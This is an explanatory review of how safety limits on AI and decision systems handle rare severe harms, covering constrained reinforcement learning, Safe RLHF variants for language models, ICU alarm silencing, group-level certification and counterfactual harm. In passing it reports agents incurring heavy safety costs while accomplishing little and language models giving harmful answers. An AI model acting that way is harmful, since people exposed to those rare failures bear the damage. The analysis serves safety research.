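In the worst 10% of episodes, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The highest figure comes from a single training run, and only PointGoal1 has results for all five algorithms.

CPO's result is the only one in this table that fits the paper's title. It met the limit on average, with a mean cost of 19, while its worst episodes averaged 139. The other eight results exceed the limit even on average, so an expected-harm check would have rejected them. For the three policies with high returns, the worst tenth of episodes accounts for only about a quarter of the total cost, so their harm is spread fairly widely. CPO's harm is much more concentrated, but its policy also achieves very little.

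A later experiment in the same paper comes closer to the theoretical worst case. On a task called PointPush1, Tetteh and Fleming's own controller had a mean cost of 20, which was within budget, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. That is about ten times the mean, the highest ratio possible, so nearly all the cost came from those episodes.

These simulations contain no people, and each episode has a single total cost. The study is therefore evidence about how cost is concentrated across outcomes, but not about whether harm would fall on the same few people.

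### Four kinds of stricter constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on PointGoal1 and two of the four on PointButton1, in 38 training runs in total.

- Feasibility gating: the agent learns to predict whether it can avoid violations from its current state. It pursues reward where it expects to stay safe, and elsewhere tries only to reduce the danger.
- Budget as state: the agent can see how much of its budget of 25 is left, which is a form of accumulated-harm variable. Once it has overspent, it receives a penalty instead of reward.
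- Tail-driven penalty: the size of the penalty depends on the worst of the last ten episodes, or on their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- Tail estimate for each action: the agent predicts the whole distribution of future cost for every action, and the penalty applies to the upper end of that distribution.

None of them produced a safe and useful policy. As the constraints tightened, the return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, this average stayed between 200 and 420.

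Cost accumulates for as long as a violation lasts, so a robot that gets stuck in a hazard can have a high cost and no return. This may partly explain how an agent could do so much harm while achieving nothing, since violations continued through much of the worst navigation episodes of Tetteh and Fleming's own controller.

They suggest this happens because the hazards are in places the robot needs to pass through, so penalising danger also penalises the task, but they say the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. It also shows only that these methods failed to find a safe and useful policy, not that none exists.

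### Why the worst episodes were easier to control in locomotion

Tetteh and Fleming got much better results with four simulated robots that walk or run. The cost here is the number of time steps in which a robot exceeds a speed limit. Their controller, OQ-SAC, penalises each action's estimated tail cost and explores actions whose results are uncertain. For three of the robots, the worst-tenth average cost was within the budget of 25 in every training run. For the fourth, it was within the budget in four of five runs and was 28.3 in the other.

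With the HalfCheetah robot, OQ-SAC had no violations and a return of 2,868. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean return of 3,255, which varied greatly between runs, and a worst-tenth average of 597. With the Hopper robot, OQ-SAC had a worst-tenth average of 1, compared with 97 for SAC-Lagrangian, but its return was also lower, at 877 compared with 1,164.

A version of OQ-SAC that penalised only average cost was also safe for both robots, so the improvement didn't depend on penalising the tail. This version's return for Hopper was higher, at 1,246. The standard algorithms could also produce safe policies if they trained with a lower budget for average cost. A mean of 2.5 guarantees a worst-tenth average of at most 25, but in practice training targets of 5 or 10 were sometimes low enough. These comparisons used one training run each.

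Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. All of OQ-SAC's test episodes with HalfCheetah were safe, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but they made up only 7% of the total.

This explanation nearly restates the result. If the ten worst episodes average at most 25, at least 91 of the 100 episodes must be within budget, so any policy with a safe tail must produce safe episodes often. A more useful explanation would predict from the task itself whether training will succeed.

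They began to examine this by varying the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the worst-tenth average rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, the return fell to 6.8 and the worst-tenth average reached 397. The result for two hazards breaks the pattern. Although 94 of 100 episodes were safe, the worst-tenth average was 116, so the six unsafe episodes must have averaged at least 177.

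The study included only one training run for each number of hazards, and none produced a safe tail. All the successes were in locomotion and all the failures in navigation, so the experiments can't separate the effect of how costs arise from other differences between the two kinds of task.

### Methods that train on the tail

Results from a modified PointGoal1 suggest that navigation isn't always so difficult. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ORAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted into OQ-SAC. With a budget of 10 and a limit on the worst quarter of episodes, ORAC had a return of 32.8 and a worst-quarter average of 10.0, while SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 35.1 and a worst-quarter average of 31.0. ORAC therefore met the budget in the worst quarter, with about 7% less return than SAC-Lagrangian.

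The budget per time step is the same in both studies, since 10 in 400 steps equals 25 in 1,000. But McCarthy and colleagues trained for five times as many steps, used longer time steps and measured the worst quarter instead of the worst tenth. Any of these could explain part of the difference. On their version of PointButton1, ORAC cut the worst-quarter average from 36.1 to 12.7, still slightly over budget, and reduced the return by 23%.

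Another experiment in the same paper separates the caution a limit requires from the caution that training adds. In a simulated maze, a short path has a cost of 2 if no guard is present and 20 if one is, while a long path always has a cost of 4. Only the long path meets a limit of 5 on CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$. SAC-Lagrangian always learned the short path. When the guard was present 10% of the time, an earlier CVaR method called WCSAC found the long path in only 30% of training runs. In the others it got stuck and took neither path, although the limit allowed the long one. ORAC, which explores more, found the long path in 80% of runs.

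In that version of the maze, the short path has the lower expected cost, at $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 20 = 3.8$, so someone who cares only about expected harm would prefer it. The CVaR limit here avoids the rare cost of 20 but leads to slightly more harm on average.

McCarthy and colleagues also tested a controller that keeps a building comfortable through occasional power cuts. ORAC brought the worst 5% of episodes within the limit, but its penalty for electricity demand was more than twice SAC-Lagrangian's. Of these control experiments, this one comes closest to measuring effects on people. However, the limit applies to a total for temperature, so the results don't show whether some occupants suffer more than others.

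*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies a family of risk measures that includes CVaR to time steps instead of whole episodes. A limit on the worst time steps can miss violations concentrated in a few episodes, which CVaR over episodes is meant to detect. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, and one policy has 10 violations in every episode while another has 1,000 violations in 1% of episodes and none in the rest. Under both policies, 1% of all time steps are violations, so CVaR over time steps is the same (ignoring discounting). Over episodes, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ is 10 for the first policy and 1,000 for the second.

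The method had no violations in any of four navigation tasks. Compared with an agent trained without constraints, it lost 89% of the reward in a button-pressing task, 38% in a goal-reaching task and 35% in a task called Circle, but gained reward in a pushing task. These figures are averages over the last ten episodes. Ten independent episodes without a violation rule out, with 95% confidence, only violation probabilities above about 26%.

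Tangri and Calliess trained agents under a chance constraint that limits the probability of exceeding a cost threshold to 2%. Their method, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality to apply this limit. They compared it with an unconstrained algorithm (PPO), a version of CPO that counts violating episodes, and two methods that limit CVaR (CPPO and CVaR-CPO). The tasks were walking on a limited battery, navigating around hazards and crossing a frozen lake. Each entry gives the probability of exceeding the threshold, followed by the reward.

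| Task | PPO | CPO | CPPO | CVaR-CPO | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 69.4%; 1,321 | 3.0%; 203 | 4.8%; 48 | 3.8%; 123 | 0.2%; 81 |
| Navigation | 51.2%; 69.0 | 6.0%; 12.1 | 4.5%; 7.3 | 1.5%; 6.4 | 1.1%; 4.0 |
| Frozen lake | 30.8%; 1.00 | 4.1%; 0.96 | 35.4%; 1.00 | 2.0%; 0.93 | 1.6%; 0.67 |

Canary met the 2% limit in all 30 training runs for walking and in 87% of runs for each of the other tasks. No other method was as reliable across all three tasks, although CVaR-CPO matched it in navigation. Every constrained method lost more than 80% of the unconstrained reward in walking and navigation. On the frozen lake, CVaR-CPO kept 93% of the reward but met the limit in only 53% of runs.

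None of the walking or navigation policies that Canary produced passed the Cantelli test. The inequality helped guide training towards policies that met the chance constraint, but a verifier that relied on it would have rejected all 60. The constraints apply to battery use, time in hazards and steps onto icy tiles, so here too there are no people who could be harmed.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines training on CVaR with formal verification. A simulated wheeled robot learns to cross an arena with eight obstacles. The method, VIA, limits the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. After training, a verifier proves bounds on the actions that the neural network can choose if each sensor reading is slightly wrong. A simulation then tries nine actions within those bounds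 and checks whether any causes a collision during the next time step.

VIA collided in 1.7% of episodes. RCPO, which limits expected cost, collided in 4.0%, while the two other CVaR methods collided in 12% and 24%. A CVaR limit therefore didn't guarantee better results than an expected-cost limit, and the training method mattered a great deal. When He and colleagues reduced VIA's tail from 90% of episodes to 10%, its collision rate fell from 12% to 1.7% and its success rate rose from 86% to 98.3%. Safety and usefulness didn't conflict in this task, because a collision also prevents the robot from reaching its goal.

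He and colleagues argue that verification detects risks that average cost does not show. RCPO had the lowest average cost, but VIA had a higher safety rate (the percentage of states that pass the check). The safety rate is also an average over states, so it can hide rare disasters too. An agent trained without any safety constraint had a safety rate of 98.4%, higher than RCPO's 97.4%, but it collided almost four times as often. When VIA controlled a physical robot, collisions rose to 8% while the safety rate stayed at about 99%. He and colleagues acknowledge that the formal proof covers only the range of possible actions. It does not establish that the moving robot is safe. The obstacles were objects, so this experiment doesn't assign harm to people either.

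### From expected cost to stochastic dominance

Developers of language models have begun to use similar limits. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model to give answers that people would prefer. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. Training then maximises average reward while keeping the average cost, over all prompts and responses, below a limit.

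Unlike injuries, these costs can be negative, so Markov's inequality doesn't apply and very safe answers can offset harmful ones. With a limit of $-10$ on the average cost, for example, 99% of answers could have a cost of $-12$ and the other 1% a cost of 188.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose comparing a model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. The new model's costs are stochastically lower if its probability of exceeding any given cost level is no higher than the reference model's. It is then at least as safe as the reference by expected cost, by any chance constraint and by CVaR at any tail size. This standard is relative, so a model can meet it and still be dangerous if the reference model is dangerous.

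Their method, RAD, trains on a looser condition. Let $Q(q)$ be the level of cost that a fraction $q$ of answers stay within, and let $w(q)$ be a weight that can emphasise the worst answers. RAD aims for

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q),\,0\big)\,dq \ge \kappa.$$

This adds up the improvements over the reference model but ignores deterioration. Suppose the reference model's answers always cost 0, while the new model's cost $-12$ in 90% of cases and 100 in the other 10%. With equal weights, the left side is $0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$, so the new model satisfies the condition with $\kappa = 10$. Its average cost is $-0.8$, so Safe RLHF with a limit of $-10$ would reject it. Chittepu and colleagues say that the condition guarantees lower risk only if there is no deterioration elsewhere, and that deterioration typically approaches zero as training proceeds. The new model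 would also fail the condition if all the weight were on the worst tenth of answers.

The RAD experiments trained a model with three billion parameters using seven choices of weights. Before safety training, 55% of this model's answers were rated safe by the cost model, and Safe RLHF raised this to 93%. The table compares the versions of RAD with Safe RLHF. For HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, another language model judged which of two answers was less harmful. The remaining comparisons were ties.

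| Weights in RAD | Answers rated safe | HarmBench wins and losses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0%, 39.8% | similar |
| One quantile (VaR) | 88% | 39.6%, 31.8% | lower |
| CVaR | 97% | 28.6%, 24.9% | lower |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2%, 28.9% | lower |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7%, 25.5% | similar |
| Power | 96% | 30.4%, 20.7% | similar |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0%, 19.9% | similar |

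The version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF on either safety measure, so considering the whole distribution wasn't enough to improve on it. The versions that emphasised worse answers mostly did better, though the differences on HarmBench were modest. The power and exponential weights improved on Safe RLHF in both tests without a clear loss of helpfulness. The CVaR version had the highest proportion of safe answers and the largest reduction in its own measure of tail risk, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's. The same cost model was used to train the systems and to rate their answers in the main test, so the HarmBench results are more independent evidence.

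### Choosing the degree of risk aversion after training

Most of these methods fix the size of the tail before training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single language model that takes the tail size $\alpha$ as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it should be. Training maximises the average score of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses to each prompt. This objective has no threshold, so it doesn't limit harm to any particular level.

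The main experiments used a small model with 70 million parameters, trained at five tail sizes and tested at four others. On a benchmark of harmful requests, where higher scores mean less harm, it scored 8.54 at $\alpha = 0.2$. The best separately trained model scored 8.58, and the original model scored $-2.83$. Telling the original model how cautious to be raised its score only to 0.98. Making $\alpha$ adjustable added about 1% to the number of parameters.

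This harm benchmark gave little reason to train on a larger tail. A model trained only on the worst tenth of responses scored 9.14 when tested at $\alpha = 0.8$, almost the same as the 9.21 of a model trained for that tail size. In a test of writing positive film reviews, training only on the worst tenth reduced the score from 0.91 to 0.79. The harm benchmark doesn't measure helpfulness, so it can't show what users lose when the model is more cautious.

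Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, control the tail without retraining the model at all. A diffusion model creates an image by gradually removing noise, and their method steers this process towards images with a low cost. It minimises a weighted combination of average cost and CVaR, plus a penalty for departing from the original model. For a given threshold $\eta$, it replaces the cost $c$ of an image with

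$$(1-\lambda)\,c + \lambda\Big(\eta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\max(c-\eta,\,0)\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the tail. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, an extra unit of cost counts for 0.5 below the threshold and 5.5 above it. The method searches for the best threshold and then samples images using the adjusted cost.

In tests with the image generator Stable Diffusion, this method improved the worst results while keeping average cost competitive. The costs reflected how compressible or attractive the images were, so the experiments tested image quality rather than harm to people. The theoretical guarantees limit how far the sampled images can depart from the intended distribution, under assumptions that include bounded costs, but they don't limit the probability of a harmful image. The method makes high-cost images less likely but never impossible, so it can't enforce a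 cap on an image's cost.

### Worst responses and worst-served users

The language-model studies both use CVaR, but they average over different things. Suppose that 100 prompts are equally common and a harmful answer costs 1. Model X gives a harmful answer to each prompt 1% of the time. Model Y always gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt and never to the others. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the possible measures are:

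| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Worst tenth of all responses, pooled | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worst tenth of responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average harm for the worst-served tenth of prompts | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Chittepu and colleagues pool all responses, so their method treats the two models as equally safe. Liu and colleagues find the worst responses to each prompt and then average over prompts, which makes Y look ten times safer than X. If each prompt came from a different person, this measure would rate Y as safer even though Y always fails the same person. Only the last measure identifies Y's problem, and neither study uses it.

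Even measuring the worst-served prompts wouldn't measure harm to people, because one person may send thousands of prompts and thousands of people may send the same one. An answer can also harm someone who never used the system, for example by helping a user stalk them. The cost models in both studies score a prompt and a response, with no record of who asked or who might get hurt. The studies' results are evidence about rare harmful answers, but they don't show whether safety training reduces the risk to the people most exposed to harm.

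## Studies of patient and user data

Patient and user data can sometimes show who is harmed even when a system meets its limit on average harm, but many records count alarms, requests or messages instead of people.

### Silenced alarms in intensive care

Monitors in intensive care units sound so many false alarms that staff can't give every alarm proper attention. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, tested a system that silences some alarms. They used 5,037 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be life-threatening. Experts had judged 1,441 of the alarms genuine and 3,596 false.

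The system estimates the probability that each alarm is genuine. It silences alarms with a low probability, keeps those with a high probability and refers the rest for review. The harmful outcome is silencing a genuine alarm, and the specification requires 95% confidence that at most 5% of silenced alarms are genuine.

Syed and Yasaei chose the cut-off for silencing alarms from 59 candidates, using 1,555 alarms outside the training data. A candidate may look best only by chance, so their method divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all 59. They did 15 runs, using five divisions of the data and three random seeds. A cut-off passed in 14 runs, and all 14 stayed within the limit on new alarms. Over the 15 runs, the system silenced an average of 57% of false alarms. Choosing the highest cut-off that met the limit in the sample silenced 83%, but exceeded the limit on new alarms in 10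 of the 15 runs.

In 6% of evaluations, the monitor had recorded the heart's electrical activity but no usable pulse signal. The table shows how many of the silenced alarms in each group were genuine.

| Limit | No usable pulse signal | Complete signals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 of 213 (7.5%) | 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) |
| 10% | 53 of 453 (11.7%) | 684 of 9,777 (7.0%) |

The group without a pulse signal exceeded both limits, but this does not violate the guarantee, which is marginal and so covers only the share of genuine alarms among all silenced alarms. With the 5% limit, that share was 3.1% for the two groups together. The group without a pulse signal contributed only 213 of the 6,346 silenced alarms, so its error rate has little effect on the combined rate. Even if 137 of those 213 alarms had been genuine (64%), the combined rate would still have been just under 5%.

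The size of the difference is uncertain. Each alarm appears once for every seed, so the counts overstate the evidence. For the worst seed, the group's error rate could plausibly be from 3.8% to 18.1%. But the group without a pulse signal had the higher rate for every seed under both limits.

These rates also don't measure how likely the system is to silence a given genuine alarm, which is probably what a patient would want to know. That likelihood can differ a lot from the rates. In a version of the system that also checked signal quality, loosening the limit from 5% to 10% raised the number of genuine alarms silenced from 105 (2.4%) to 690 (16%) out of 4,323. Nobody can calculate the risk to each patient from this dataset, because it contains no patient identifiers.

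Certifying the alarms without a pulse signal separately would take far more data. Even for a single cut-off fixed in advance, a verifier needs 59 silenced alarms, none genuine, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. A sample of 1,555 alarms would include about 94 without a pulse signal, and the system silences only about a quarter of those. Syed and Yasaei project that about 2,000 alarms would be enough to certify the overall 5% limit in every run. If the smaller group needed 2,000 of its own, the full sample would have to exceed 30,000. An option that needs less data is never to silence alarms without a pulse signal. Staff would hear more false alarms from those monitors, and Syed and Yasaei call this choice a policy decision rather than a statistical one.

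### Certifying each group separately

AI assistants have the same problem with small groups. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) studies a system that sorts requests into types, such as weather or reminders, and reuses a stored response when it is confident of the type. The harmful outcome is reusing a response meant for another type of request, which is limited to 10% of requests with 90% confidence.

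On MASSIVE, a dataset with eight types of request, one of Basu's methods certified the limit overall while answering 94% of requests from storage. When Basu tested each type separately, only calendar requests passed, and the system could answer 61% of those from storage. Calendar requests had 167 test examples, while the other seven types had between 32 and 78 each. On a second dataset, none of the 20 types passed, and the largest had 16 examples.

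Basu recommends about 120 examples for each type. That number depends on the statistical bound, since an exact binomial test of the same limit needs only 22 examples if none of them is an error. The choice of bound may explain some of the failures on MASSIVE, but 16 examples are too few even for the exact test.

Separate certification can work when groups are larger. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (Baghi, 2026) studied systems that start with some of their inputs and can obtain others at a cost. It grouped cases by which inputs the system had when it decided whether to answer. On a dataset with text, audio and video, the limit on the error rate among answered cases was 0.10. With one confidence threshold for all groups, the worst group's error rate was between 0.108 and 0.128, depending on how the system chose which input to obtain. With a separate threshold for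 each group, it was at most 0.034.

The system achieved this partly by refusing to answer. In a related test on the same data, it answered 99% of cases when it had every input and about 35% when audio or video was missing. It answered none when text was missing, so that group had no errors. Over all groups, the system answered about as often as it did with a single threshold (35.0% compared with 34.2%), so readers can't tell from the overall answer rate which groups lost answers.

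An error here also means a disagreement with a model that uses all the inputs, and that model is right only about half the time. The 0.034 therefore measures how often having all the inputs would change an answer, not how often the answer is wrong.

Each group's limit held separately with 90% confidence. Requiring all of them to hold together with 90% confidence reduced the share of cases answered from 35.0% to 30.5%. On a smaller dataset from wearable sensors, the share fell from 36.2% to 1.4%.

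No method can give a useful guarantee for every exact description of a person, so someone has to choose the groups. Baghi's test on heart recordings shows how much this choice matters. The system looked for signs of a heart attack in one recording from each of 1,904 patients. It started with one electrical signal and used more when its confidence was low. Baghi certified a 10% limit on disagreement with a cardiologist's diagnosis separately for each of the three stages at which the system could stop.

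The system answered for 71.2% of patients and disagreed with the cardiologist in 7.4% of those cases. But it answered for only 53.5% of the patients with a heart attack diagnosis, and about a third of those answers were wrong. So about 18% of all patients with this diagnosis got a wrong answer, compared with about 1% of the others. A separate limit on errors among patients with heart attacks would have exposed the problem. But the system couldn't use a stricter threshold for these patients, because it doesn't know the diagnosis in advance.

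### Treating people only when harm is unlikely

An error rate doesn't show whether the people affected would have been better off without the system. Two studies from 2026 therefore limit or penalise counterfactual harm. This harm cannot be fully determined from data, because nobody observes the same person's outcome under both actions.

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, consider outcomes that are either good (1) or bad (0). Write $Y(1)$ for a person's outcome with treatment and $Y(0)$ for their outcome without it. Treatment harms a person if $Y(1) = 0$ and $Y(0) = 1$. For a new person from the same population, the guarantee is

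$$P\big(\text{treated},\; Y(1) = 0,\; Y(0) = 1\big) \le \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the chosen limit.

The method uses data from a randomised trial. A participant counts as possibly harmed if they received the treatment and did badly, or didn't receive it and did well. This includes everyone whom the treatment would harm, whichever group they were in, along with many people whom it wouldn't. A statistical model then ranks people by how favourable treatment looks for them. Suppose the trial provides $n$ participants for comparison, and $k$ of those who were possibly harmed rank at least as favourably as the new person. The method treats the new person only if

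$$\frac{1+k}{1+n} \le \eta.$$

We can see why this works by ranking, among the $n$ participants and the new person, only those whom treatment would harm. The rule can treat someone in this ranking only if they are among the first $\eta(n+1)$. The new person is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ people, so the probability that the rule treats and harms them is at most $\eta$. This bound holds even if the model ranks people badly, but the method is then less useful.

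Counting everyone who was possibly harmed can greatly overestimate the number who were. If 90% of people do well with treatment and 50% do well without it, the bad outcomes among treated participants limit the share harmed to 10%, while the good outcomes among untreated participants limit it only to 50%. For each kind of person, Jin and Egami's method therefore uses whichever trial group is expected to give the smaller upper bound.

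They applied it to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. People in the control group had a neutral conversation with ChatGPT instead. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 afterwards, so a harmed person is someone who would have scored below 50 after a neutral conversation but didn't after the persuasive one. With a harm limit of 2.5%, the results for 667 people outside the training and calibration data were:

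| Policy | People treated | Estimated harm rate | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| New method, most good outcomes | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| New method, most people treated | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |

The method kept most of the benefit while excluding fewer than a tenth of the participants. The harm rates are estimates designed to be too high rather than too low. Their standard errors are about one percentage point, so this test can't measure precisely how much harm the method prevented.

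The guarantee limits the average probability of harm across new people, not each person's probability. It allows an expected 25 in 1,000 new people to be harmed, and those 25 could all share the same characteristics. Policy B, which always injures the same person in 1,000, would easily meet the limit. The probability is also averaged over the random selection of trial participants, so a policy learned from an unlucky sample can exceed the limit.

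One of Jin and Egami's simulations shows that, under the same limit, who is harmed can depend on what the method maximises. In a population of three groups, the largest had both the most to gain from treatment and the highest potential rate of harm. With a limit of 1%, the version of the method that maximises good outcomes gave most of its treatments to this group, while the version that maximises the number of people treated gave most of its treatments to the other two.

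Applying the method separately to each subgroup extends the guarantee to an average member of each. But with a limit of 2.5%, a subgroup needs at least 39 participants for comparison before the method can treat anyone in it, because $1/(1+n)$ is above 0.025 when $n$ is below 39.

### Penalising harm over a series of decisions

In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) study sequences of treatment decisions. They say an action $a$ harms a person if it leads to a worse outcome than a reference action $a'$ would have. The harm rate is the probability of such harm among people in the same recorded state $x$, and the harm value is the average loss it causes.

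In one example, four patients can each have surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but it gives a worse result than medication in half the cases. Surgery followed by medication reduces the total to 29 and the average harm rate to a quarter. The average harm rate doesn't show whether the same patients are harmed at both steps.

Their method doesn't impose a limit on harm. It subtracts a penalty from each outcome, giving a score of

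$$Y(a) - \beta\,P\big(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid x\big),$$

and then trains on this score with a standard algorithm. In the example, ignoring discounting, surgery followed by medication scores higher only if $\beta$ is above 0.5. Since the harm rate can't exceed 1, the penalty can't exceed $\beta$. In a single decision, an action whose average outcome beats the reference by more than $\beta$ therefore always scores higher, however many people it harms.

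To estimate the harm rate, Li and colleagues assume how a person's outcomes under the two actions are correlated. If surgery is better by 1 on average and both outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the harm rate is about 1% for a correlation of 0.9, 24% for a correlation of zero, and 30% for a correlation of $-0.9$. The correct correlation can't be determined from data, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

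In simulations, their method reduced harm while keeping outcomes fairly good. They also applied it to data on HIV treatment, where the treatment that best suppresses the virus on average can fail some patients. They prove an upper bound on the harm rate under further assumptions, but this bound doesn't protect every person either, because two patients in the same recorded state get the same estimated risk even if surgery would always harm one and never the other.

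### Chatbot rates per message and per user

The most relevant figures for chatbots come from OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes its work with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicide or self-harm risk, and about 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. OpenAI cautioned that the estimates were rough and the categories overlapped, so adding them would count some people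 more than once.

The share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages that do, and neither figure can be calculated from the other. Suppose a million people send 20 messages each in a week. If 0.01% of messages show these signs, that is 2,000 messages, which could come from 2,000 people who sent one each or from 100 people who sent 20 each. If 0.07% of users show them, the messages come from 700 people, who sent about three each on average. All these cases would be the same under a limit on the rate per message, although they differ greatly in how many people are affected and how badly.

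Weekly rates also don't show whether the same people are counted each week. If the same million people used the chatbot every week, a constant weekly rate of 0.07% could mean anywhere from 700 to 36,400 people over a year.

Checking messages one at a time can miss risks that build up over a conversation. OpenAI has since described recognising such risks as a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signs can be subtle and spread across many messages. A specification that covers such harm needs a record of each user's earlier messages, similar to the accumulated-harm variable.

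These figures count signs of distress in what people write, so they don't show how much harm ChatGPT causes. Someone already in distress may turn to a chatbot for help, and the conversation might make things worse, make them better or have no effect. According to heise online, OpenAI expected its updated model to respond as intended in 92% of conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, up from 27%, but these percentages measure the quality of the replies rather than their effect on users.

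To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it, ideally in a randomised trial. Such a trial would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14%. It would still estimate only the average effect, not how many people the chatbot harmed.
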